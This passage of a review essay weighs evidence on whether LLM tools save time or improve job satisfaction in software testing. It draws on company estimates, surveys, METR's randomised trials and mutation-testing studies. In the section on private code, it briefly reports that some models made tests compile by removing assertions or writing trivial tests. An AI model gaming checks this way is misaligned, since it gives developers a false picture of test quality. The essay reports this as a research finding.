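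The thesis concludes that the tools significantly improve efficiency, but the counts show only which problems the tools were built to address. For each tool, one developer decided which problems to tick off. A tool that addresses "excessive time spent writing test cases" could save ten minutes or ten hours. Magnus left comparing testing before and after the tools to future work.

Other companies have the same trouble. Kemell, Saarikallio and colleagues (2025), in *Still just personal assistants?*, held 15 interviews about generative AI at seven European companies and observed one of them over a longer period. One of the companies' main difficulties was measuring the tools' positive impact. People still used generative AI mostly as a personal assistant. That probably makes measurement harder, because the savings are many small amounts of individual working time that don't appear in any budget.

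Researchers worked on this difficult problem before LLMs arrived. *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Tools* (2019) presents a method that replays the recorded history of a program's code to estimate what it would have cost to write and maintain automated interface tests for it. The researchers tried it at a Swedish company that makes a web application. A company could test an AI tool this way by replaying the past year of its own code history and recording how long people spend reviewing and repairing the tests.

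Alégroth and colleagues used times they measured at Saab to model a fictional project, in which automated interface tests became cheaper than manual testing after about 45 weeks. They counted only costs, not benefits such as better quality. A similar delay could mislead a company that judges an AI tool after a three-month pilot, because it may see mostly set-up and little of the savings or the upkeep.

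### Unmeasured savings or relocated work

Proponents can argue that companies may be saving money even if no accounts show it. The voluntary spread of NL2Test is indirect evidence of a benefit. Bhati cites three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, so in coding, at least, the gain has been measured and not just perceived. The models usually cost very little compared with the pay of the people who use them. Some of the largest benefits, such as prevented failures, are also the hardest for companies to record.

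Sceptics reply that the tools move work from writing tests to checking them. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) states that AI-generated tests are worth something only if people also review them, and that this review risks becoming superficial. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) shows how much the need for review can matter in another field, security operations centres, where analysts sort through warnings of possible attacks. Its calculation, which is similar to the one above, includes the time analysts spend validating the model's answers, and it finds adoption unprofitable in most of the set-ups it compares. Testing differs because a computer can run generated tests and discard the broken ones before anybody reads them, whereas an analyst usually has to judge a model's answer herself.

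Meta tried to avoid the trade-off by sending developers a short question instead of a test. Becker and colleagues say the question has a negligible effect on developers' speed. But other engineers were still reviewing candidates by hand, so some of the checking had only moved to different people.

Both sides can be right about different tasks, because the saving depends mostly on how long a test takes to check compared with how long it takes to write. In a framework conversion, the old test supplies the expected result and a machine does most of the checking, so the tool saves time under almost any reasonable estimate of review time. When a tool writes a new test for a vague requirement, a person still has to work out what the program should do, which is often the slow part of writing a test. The saving may then be small or negative, and a company can find out only by timing the review.

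## Job satisfaction and changes in testers' work

Companies also expect AI tools to make testing a better job. They argue that testers spend much of their day on dull work, such as writing routine test cases and searching logs. A tool could do this work and leave testers the parts that need judgement, such as working out how a new feature might fail. Karhu and colleagues found higher job satisfaction reported as an expected benefit in three studies and as an observed benefit in none.

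Saving time with AI tools may not make testers more satisfied with their work. Somebody has to check the tool's output, which can be as dull as writing tests. Testers who seldom write tests themselves may become worse at judging them. Testers who fear losing their jobs to the tool are also unlikely to enjoy the time it saves.

"Satisfaction" can refer to the tool, the task or the job. A tester can like a tool because it is quick and easy to use, and she can enjoy a particular task more when she uses it. Her satisfaction with the job also depends on her colleagues, her prospects and the rest of her work. She might like a tool that drafts her test cases and still find the job duller because she now spends her afternoons reading drafts.

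*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues that asked 481 programmers about five activities. The programmers most wanted to delegate writing tests and writing texts such as documentation, the activities they enjoyed least. But developers write tests alongside the features they want to build, while for many testers designing tests is the core of the job, so a tool that takes over a developer's dullest task could also take over a tester's most interesting one.

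### Tracing faults with log summaries at Volvo Cars

In *From Logs to Lessons*, Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) measured how a testing task felt with and without an LLM, working with engineers at Volvo Cars who trace faults every day. When an automated test of the car's software fails, a specialist reads the logs, works out which part is probably at fault and writes a report for the team responsible. The logs in the study were as large as 727 megabytes. The researchers' tool splits a log into pieces, has GPT-4o summarise each piece, and combines the results into a short list of errors and suggestions.

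Eight engineers took part in ten sessions. They booked a session when a real test failed, so the researchers did not choose the faults. Two engineers with the same specialism worked separately on each of the five faults, one with summaries and one without. They had up to an hour per session and explained their thinking aloud. Two engineers did two sessions, one with summaries and one without, on different faults.

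After each session, the engineers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Hart and Staveland developed it at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). The index covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, one's own performance, effort and frustration, but Ekström and colleagues left out physical demand.

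The engineer compares the five remaining aspects in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributes more to her load. An aspect's weight is the number of times she picks it, so the weights from the ten pairs add up to ten. She then rates each aspect from 0 to 100, and her score is the weighted average of the ratings. Suppose she picks mental demand four times, effort three times, time pressure twice and frustration once, and rates them 80, 60, 40 and 20. Her score is (320 + 180 + 80 + 20) ÷ 10 = 60. If she had rated frustration 50 instead, her score would rise only to 63.

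| Median score, 0 to 100 | With summaries (5 sessions) | Without (5 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall load | 63 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |

The summaries did not reduce overall mental load, and the median was slightly higher with them. Median frustration was ten points lower with the summaries, but with five sessions on each side, the median is the score from a single session, and a different engineer on a different day could have reversed the order. The upper quartile for frustration was higher with summaries, so they did not help the engineers who did get frustrated. Ekström and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because the sample was too small.

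The interviews after the sessions help explain the extra effort. The summaries covered unfiltered logs and gave irrelevant messages as much weight as important ones. Most engineers read their summary near the start and then went back to the raw logs, so it added to their reading. Some had to be reminded that they had a summary. All the engineers who generated new summaries from filtered logs during the session found them more useful.

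Several engineers thought a bad summary could do no harm, since they could discard it and carry on as usual. The effort ratings give some reason to doubt that, though five sessions are too few to be sure. The engineers were not fully satisfied with the tool but hoped it would improve. The researchers asked them about the tool and about frustration during the session, but not about their jobs.

The engineers also described the dullest part of their work, which was downloading logs, opening them by hand and setting the same filters again for each retry. The LLM tool did none of that. It did part of the reading and interpreting, which is the more skilled work. Ordinary automation could probably handle most of the repetitive steps.

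### What testers check and what they distrust

*Software Testing with Large Language Models* reports interviews with 15 testers, held between October 2024 and January 2025. The testers had used LLMs mostly to produce drafts and look things up. Eight used them to write test cases and scenarios, seven to write or improve test scripts, and seven to research problems they would once have taken to an online forum. Five used them for documentation and five to help run tests. Only one mentioned using them to analyse logs.

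These testers make the final decision themselves. They tell the LLM what they want to test, read the answer, add missing details and ask again. One tester described asking the LLM to tidy up a browser test script and accepting the new version only if the changes made sense. Another treated generated test cases as a skeleton to improve. The testers checked whether the output was accurate, readable and easy to maintain. Some compared answers from several tools or supplied project documents for the LLM to work from.

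Nine of the 15 had received wrong, incomplete or invented answers, so they had reason to check them. Seven worried about leaking confidential information, since a useful request often contains details of an internal system. Three had trouble learning to write good requests, and three feared becoming dependent on the tool. Besides saved time, the benefits the group mentioned included higher productivity, better coverage and help with learning.

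The researchers do not list more enjoyable work among the benefits. They asked an open question about benefits and none about enjoyment, so this is only weak evidence against the expected mechanism. One tester's praise suggests that LLMs could even make the work less enjoyable for some testers. The tester said "You don't waste time thinking too much", because an LLM offers something to use or discard, but that thinking is the interesting part for testers who like working out what could go wrong.

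Dasanayake and colleagues did not ask about job satisfaction in their survey of 64 people in testing either, but one answer bears on how the work might change. Twelve of the 34 AI users chose testing at the requirements or design stage as one of the three most important opportunities, compared with four of the 30 non-users. Such early testing, which can find a gap in a written rule before anyone builds the feature, is the sort of work that AI is supposed to leave time for. Respondents were expressing a hope, and the survey did not establish whether AI users spent more time on this work.

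### Developers who like the tool

Several studies show that developers can like AI tools without enjoying their work more. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied 22 employees of the software company SAP, nearly all developers. Sixteen were satisfied or very satisfied with AI tools, and none was dissatisfied. Everyone who rated the statement that AI helps with monotonous tasks agreed with it. Yet the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work" averaged 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, and ten people disagreed with it.

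Satisfaction with a tool is also a poor guide to time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86 percent of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60 percent reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so reported time saved accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in satisfaction. The ratings in Uber's AutoCover survey are also opinions of a tool and its output, not measurements of time saved.

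In the SAP study's controlled sessions, which included writing unit tests, developers reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index when they used either Copilot's code suggestions or its chat window. Those who used both reported about the same workload as without Copilot. During three days of normal work, the same developers rated development tasks as more mentally demanding when they used AI (4.72 compared with 4.14), and their productivity ratings were not significantly higher.

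Developers may have used AI for their harder tasks, in which case the higher load came from the tasks, not the tool. The wider research does not settle the question. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) reviewed 39 studies, and the six that measured mental load with the NASA Task Load Index had mixed findings.

Mali and colleagues came closer to testing whether AI removes dull work. Between June and September 2026, they asked 48 people who programmed with AI, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences both for programming with AI and for programming without it. Respondents reported repeating the same type of task about as often with AI as without. Ratings for writing unit tests by hand also barely differed, at 3.48 with AI and 3.40 without.

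The larger differences were in ratings of what makes the work absorbing. Agreement with a statement about deep focus, in which time passes unnoticed, fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.02 with it. Ratings of control over the design of the code fell from 4.54 to 3.38. Respondents also reported switching between tasks more often and losing track of what their code was supposed to do. These ratings are partly recollections of how programming used to feel, and people may remember it too fondly. The survey did not ask about job satisfaction.

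Other surveys found more mixed results. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reports that more developers had manageable workloads and fewer felt uninterested in their daily work, but exhaustion remained high. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed 94 engineers over time. Their ratings improved for how quickly they received feedback. Their ratings for mental load and flow (being absorbed in a task) got slightly worse, but neither change was statistically significant.

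### When checking is already the job

The shift from producing work to checking it might bother testers less than developers, because testers' job is already to check other people's work. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it began introducing AI tools. Ten were software engineers and three worked in testing. The researchers counted how many people in each role described each kind of strain at least once.

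| Kind of strain | Software engineers (10) | Testing staff (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about constant, unpredictable change | 10 | 3 |
| Anxiety about answering for AI output | 10 | 1 |
| Loss of meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 |
| Disrupted professional identity | 10 | 0 |
| Heavier mental workload | 7 | 0 |

Several engineers felt that the finished product was no longer theirs. A test engineer, by contrast, said that AI helped her find gaps in her tests and that she liked working with it. She probably also said that she had found no use for it in testing that made her work more efficient, though the researchers label the speaker inconsistently. If she did, she enjoyed a task more with AI without saving time on it.

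Three people can't represent testers in general, and all the interviewees had volunteered. The counts record only whether someone mentioned a strain, not how severe it was. The test manager was less hopeful than the test engineer and feared that the job would become boring, "basically reviewing stuff, which nobody likes".

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, collected many similar complaints from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, only two of whom worked in quality assurance. Fifty-eight described their technical work as shifting from building things to checking and correcting what AI had built. One said reviewing code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch would have. However, the researchers had asked respondents to describe times when AI made work harder or more stressful, so the answers don't show how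 common these problems are. Thirteen people still reported no difficulty.

A testing director at the consultancy CGI in Finland gives a much happier account in a blog post, *Habit of AI in Quality Engineering* (2025). The director uses more than 20 AI agents to explore software and to record knowledge that testers used to carry in their heads. The director says measuring the time saved is not feasible but describes a real change in their own testing. The director leads the company's AI testing business and decides how to use the agents. A tester with a queue of generated tests to approve may not have that freedom.

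### Skills

Some testers and developers fear losing their skills. One of the 15 interviewed testers worried about no longer being able to create a simple scenario without AI. At the Danish company, the test engineer tried to solve problems herself before asking the tool, and a lead developer began each day by writing code by hand. Such habits protect skills but use up some of the time that AI saves. Neither interview study tested whether anyone's skills had declined.

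AI can also help people learn. Another of the 15 testers described interns who, with an LLM's help, handled tasks that would normally have taken them months to learn. At Volvo Cars, where new testers learn mostly by practice, the engineers hoped that AI summaries would help them get started. But new testers are also the least able to notice when a summary is wrong. An engineer with 13 years of experience in tracing faults noticed that one summary had flagged normal behaviour as a problem, and said that someone who did not know the system might have been misled.

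Experience also seems to affect what people feel they have lost. In Mali and colleagues' survey, the 34 people with at least five years of programming experience gave clearly lower ratings with AI than without it, by an average of 0.64 points. The researchers detected no difference among the 14 people with less experience, but 12 of them had programmed without AI for two years or less and had little to compare it with.

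### Job security

All three people in testing at the Danish company were distressed that AI made their future unpredictable. The test manager said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". Staff rated their own use of AI on the company's five-level scale, and she connected such measurements with news of people losing their jobs. The study does not report that the company dismissed any testers.

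Of the 121 professionals surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues, 55 described insecurity about whether software careers would remain viable, and 21 worried about how newcomers would enter the profession. One respondent had taken over data-science work after layoffs they attributed to AI. Another 29 saw AI as an opportunity or as no threat.

Earlier surveys found less immediate concern about job loss. *At What Cost?* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 39 software professionals in Brazil and another of 99 programmers. Most respondents in both felt no immediate threat to their jobs, but many were unsure about the long term. *The Fast and Spurious* reports more confidence in job security. These samples are too different to show that fear has grown, and nearly all the evidence comes from developers.

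Testers have reason for this fear, because a company can turn saved hours into money by ending a contract tester's assignment. The tester then loses the job that the tool was supposed to improve. Fear can also reduce the time savings. The Danish test manager declined to try more advanced AI integrations because she expected a mistake to have worse consequences for someone in her role than for others.

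## How far the evidence can be trusted

Every figure for time saved needs a comparison with the same work done without the tool. How far the results can be trusted depends largely on how researchers get that comparison.

### From vendor claims to randomised trials

A vendor's claim without a source is the weakest evidence. When ACCELQ promises 70 percent less testing time, a buyer can't tell what the company compared. An opinion survey is better because it draws on people who have used the tools, but each respondent has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. A company estimate gives that guess in hours per test or per file, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. It is still a guess, and the times that Airbnb and Asana implied for converting one test file differ by a factor of about 15.

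Deployment logs reliably record counts rather than opinions, such as how many generated tests ran and how many the engineers kept, but they usually include no record of anyone doing the same work without the tool. Test selection is an exception, because a computer can run both the full set of tests and the selected ones on the same code changes.

An experiment with an earlier control group compares people using the tool with people who worked without it, under the same conditions, in a previous study. Both results come from real work, but the groups may differ in skill or training. A randomised trial assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance, so such differences tend to even out if there are enough people or tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial with programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer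 Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses a method from economics that falls between deployment logs and trials. It analyses 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, so firms that had not yet adopted a tool can serve as the comparison for firms that had. The method assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed alike, which is doubtful if fast-growing firms adopt first.

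The ranking applies only to how much time a tool saves. On whether engineers want to keep what the tool writes, a log of thousands of tests is better evidence than a small trial. The table sorts the main studies by their design.

| Design | Study | What it measured | Compared with | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor claim | ACCELQ, Perfecto | "Testing time" and "efficiency", both undefined | Nothing stated | Expected benefits |
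| Opinion survey | Capgemini | Respondents' judgement of productivity | Their impression of work without AI | Expected benefits |
| Opinion survey | Dasanayake and colleagues | Agreement with statements about AI | Answers from non-users | Expected benefits |
| Opinion survey | Mali and colleagues | Ratings of programming with AI | The same people's ratings of programming without it | Job satisfaction |
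| Company estimate | Uber's talk on AutoCover | Coverage, converted into hours | An unexplained conversion | Unit tests |
| Company estimate | Singh and colleagues (Salesforce) | Engineer days per module | Days by hand, from an unexplained source | Unit tests |
| Company estimate | Fonseca and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | The tool's running time | Staff estimates of manual work | Requirements |
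| Company estimate | Harnot and colleagues | Running time plus estimated corrections | A rate of about one test an hour | Requirements |
| Company estimate | Airbnb, Asana | Engineering time for a conversion | The company's forecast for manual work | Converting tests |
| Company estimate | *DragonCrawl* | Cost of the models | Estimated value of saved developer time | Money |
| Deployment log | Alshahwan and colleagues, Rastenis and colleagues | Tests that worked and tests that engineers kept | No group working by hand | Unit tests |
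| Deployment log | You and colleagues | Tests that engineers adopted | No group working by hand | Requirements |
| Deployment log | Milanese and colleagues | Test code in accepted changes | Similar changes without signs of an agent | Unit tests |
| Deployment log | Becker, Chen and colleagues (Meta) | Suspicious test failures and confirmed bugs | Simpler ways of generating tests | Catching bugs |
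| Deployment log | Plyusnin and colleagues, Kondareddy and colleagues | Failures caught and time to a result | A full run, an older tool or the old schedule | Catching bugs |
| Experiment with an earlier control group | Ramler and colleagues | Tests, coverage and bugs found in an hour | Students who worked by hand years earlier | Unit tests |
| Experiment with a parallel control group | Ekström and colleagues | Perceived workload | Colleagues tracing the same fault without summaries | Job satisfaction |
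| Randomised trial | Fang and colleagues | Tests written and requirements covered | A different AI tool | Unit tests |
| Randomised trial | Becker, Rush and colleagues (METR) | Time per programming task | The same developers' tasks without AI | This section |

No study in the table randomly assigned people to test software with or without an LLM. Fang and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help, and METR studied programming in general. Ramler and colleagues made the best comparison of testing with an LLM and testing by hand, but they fixed the time at an hour and measured output rather than time saved.

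### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks in all.

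Before starting, the developers in METR's study expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. The economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for predictions were even further off, expecting reductions of 39 and 38 percent.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown would mean that developers who thought AI had made them much faster were wrong. They could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is what people have to judge in a survey on time savings.

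The screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the tool, wait for it and read its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

For testing, the trial mainly weakens the surveys and estimates that rely on people's own sense of speed. It doesn't show that AI tools slow testing down. The researchers found signs that the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. A tester who checks a feature that somebody else built usually knows the code less well, and a computer can reject many bad unit tests before anyone reads them. Capgemini's respondents may have overestimated their gain of 19 percent, but nobody knows by how much, and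 the developers' error in judging their own speed can't be used to correct that figure.

People still report large gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### The developers who would not work without AI

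METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers from the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

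The main problem was finding volunteers. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and METR believes its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

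Volunteers can also bias a result in the other direction. This may have happened in Dasanayake and colleagues' survey, because people who like AI had more reason to answer it.

Some developers in METR's study also wrote different amounts of tests and documentation with AI than without it. A study that measures only time misses any gain from extra tests, so it needs to set the amount of testing for each task, or at least record it.

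### Guesswork, interested authors and missing failures

Even a careful estimate of how long work would have taken without AI can overstate the time saved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had LLMs judge how long engineers would have needed to do without AI what they had done with it. Epoch AI calls the implied saving an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The same reasoning applies to Uber's figure of 21,000 hours saved.

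Many of the people who evaluate these tools work for the companies that own them. This may be the only way to get data, because outsiders seldom get access to a company's code. Rastenis and colleagues, who evaluated AutoCover for Uber, published some results that weaken the case for building it, such as Claude Code reaching the same coverage within an hour. But they also chose the comparisons, and an independent team might have had experts rate tests from the newest competitors as well as from the oldest version of Cursor.

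Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures. In *Tracking the Moving Target*, Azanza, Pérez Lamancha and Pizarro (2025) describe how LKS Next, a Spanish technology consultancy, tried GitHub Copilot for writing tests in March 2024. Most of the tests did not compile, and the researchers judged that investing in the tool would probably have increased the testing effort. They published this failure together with later trials from the same year, which gave much better results. A company that gave up after the first trial would probably not have written a paper, and nobody can count the companies that did give up.

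### What outsiders can check

In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Software Testing and Beyond*, published in *Acta Informatica Pragensia*, Lisaru and Kifor (2026) examined how well published research supports its claims. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work from 2015 to 2025 on AI and software testing or software quality. They kept English-language, open-access papers with at least two citations, and had 72 after removing unrelated papers and duplicates.

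The reviewers recorded ten items for each of the 72 papers, including where the evidence came from, whether the paper reported measurements and whether its code or data were public. Thirty-one papers described laboratory work or simulations, three described industrial studies, and ten mixed the two. The other 28 were reviews of earlier research, guidelines or conceptual papers. Only four papers combined an industrial or mixed setting with public materials and measured outcomes, including one of the ten on generative AI.

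Fewer papers had an industrial setting than had public materials or reported measurements. Only 13 of the 72 papers had an industrial or mixed setting, and four of those had both public materials and measurements. Of the 18 papers with public materials, 16 also reported measurements.

The figure of four in 72 makes the research look somewhat worse than it is, because a review or guideline could hardly meet all three conditions. Without reviews and guidelines, the share is four in 44, or 9 percent. Also, only 32 of the 72 papers are mainly about using AI to test software, while the others cover testing AI systems or related topics. However, a measured outcome may be the accuracy of a program that predicts bugs, so the four papers may not contain any figures for time saved.

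The sample also misses a lot of recent work. Lisaru and Kifor acknowledge that requiring two citations works against new papers, and ten papers on generative AI is very few when a survey of unit-test generation alone covers 178 publications. The one-in-ten figure is therefore only a rough indication. Lisaru and Kifor do describe one useful model for future studies. Leotta and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of automating tests by total effort over several releases, and tests written in plain language usually took the least. That study predates current LLM tools, but a company could use the same design to evaluate them.

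### High coverage on code the models had never seen

Many studies judge generated tests by coverage, but Liang and colleagues warn that higher coverage, agreement with a reference program and finding a violated requirement are different kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Bekmyradov, 2026) found that the difference is large in practice.

Bekmyradov had four LLMs from 2025 write unit tests for part of SAP HANA, whose private code the models can't have seen in training, and for LevelDB, a small open-source database. Mutation testing showed how many deliberately inserted bugs the tests caught. The table shows the results when the models received the source files and header files, which declare the functions and data types the code uses.

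| Author of the tests | HANA: lines covered | HANA: inserted bugs caught | LevelDB: lines covered | LevelDB: inserted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 25% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62% | 17% | 76% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45% | 9% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 11% | 73% | 100% |
| People (existing tests) | Confidential | Confidential | 74% | 53% |

On HANA, Claude 4 Sonnet covered slightly more lines than GPT-5 but caught fewer bugs, so a company that chose by coverage would have picked the weaker tests. GPT-5's tests ran 61 percent of the lines but missed three quarters of the inserted bugs. Some models got tests to compile by removing assertions or writing trivial tests. One trivial test put 10, 20 and 30 into a list and checked that the list contained those three numbers.

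The scores on LevelDB also need some caution. The tests cover 72 percent of the lines but are scored as catching every bug. A test can't catch a bug in a line it never runs, so the score probably leaves out code that the tests don't run.

Bekmyradov thinks the models did so well on LevelDB because they had seen its public tests in training. Header files also helped much more on HANA than on LevelDB, which fits this explanation, since a model that remembers a program needs less information about it. But HANA is also far larger and more complicated, and the study can't separate the two causes. The older GPT-4o also did worse on HANA than on open-source code in another experiment, though the gap was smaller. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), 46 percent of GPT-4o's changes to HANA's tests compiled, compared with 67 percent for the open-source database MySQL. MySQL is also large,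 so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Pasternak and colleagues found that agents' tests caught more inserted bugs than people's tests, but the study used public projects, and familiarity with the code may have helped the agents. Results from public projects may therefore be too optimistic for companies with private code.

Outsiders can't recheck results that come from private code. Bekmyradov reports that the LLMs' tests performed substantially worse than SAP's full set of human-written tests, but readers can't find out how much worse because SAP keeps the scores of the human-written tests confidential. This trade-off is hard to avoid, since publishing the code would let others check the study but would also let future models train on it.

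### Why results age in both directions

Most of the studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so they may understate what today's tools can do. LKS Next repeated its evaluation during 2024 to see how quickly results go out of date. Its quality engineers wrote reference tests for seven Java functions, and Azanza and colleagues scored the AI-generated tests out of 100. Half the score depended on automatic checks, such as coverage and compilation, and the other half on how well the tests matched the experts' standards.

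| Date | Model | Compilation errors | Lines covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4, first instructions | 31 | 39% | 32 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4, refined instructions | 3 | 66% | 68 |
| December 2024 | o1-mini | 7 | 29% | 64 |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 96% | 91 |
| December 2024 | o1-preview | 0 | 98% | 92 |

The score nearly tripled in nine months, but more than half of the gain came before the model changed. Between March and May the researchers improved only their instructions, for example by demanding full coverage and telling the model to ask about missing context. About half of that improvement came from fewer compilation errors. A company that tests a tool in its first weeks may therefore be measuring its own inexperience as well as the tool. A newer model didn't always help, since o1-mini scored lower than GPT-4 with the refined instructions.

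The functions were small, and some, such as checks for prime numbers and palindromes, are textbook exercises. The researchers avoided projects with public tests, but the models had surely seen similar functions. This probably explains much of why models from 2024 covered over 95 percent of the lines here, while GPT-5, a newer model, covered only 61 percent on HANA. The researchers also did not report how long the engineers took to write the reference tests or review the generated ones, so the scores show better tests but not how much time they save.

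AI models have continued to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast as people using an already strong model. The task had a clear score, the program's running time, so the result is more relevant to converting old tests than to interpreting vague requirements.

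Older results can also overstate what a company would save today. One reason is that the alternatives keep improving, as general coding agents did after Uber built AutoCover. A specialized tool then saves less time by comparison, even if it gets no worse.

A saving measured in a small trial may also shrink when everyone uses the tool. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents made programmers more productive but that output rose by less, because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Generated tests go through the same reviews, so a company-wide rollout might create a backlog that a pilot with ten engineers would be too small to cause.

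A company can follow both kinds of change by repeating the same evaluation on its own code, as LKS Next did, and timing its reviewers. Judging the tests by hand took the experts so much time that LKS Next limited its set to seven functions.
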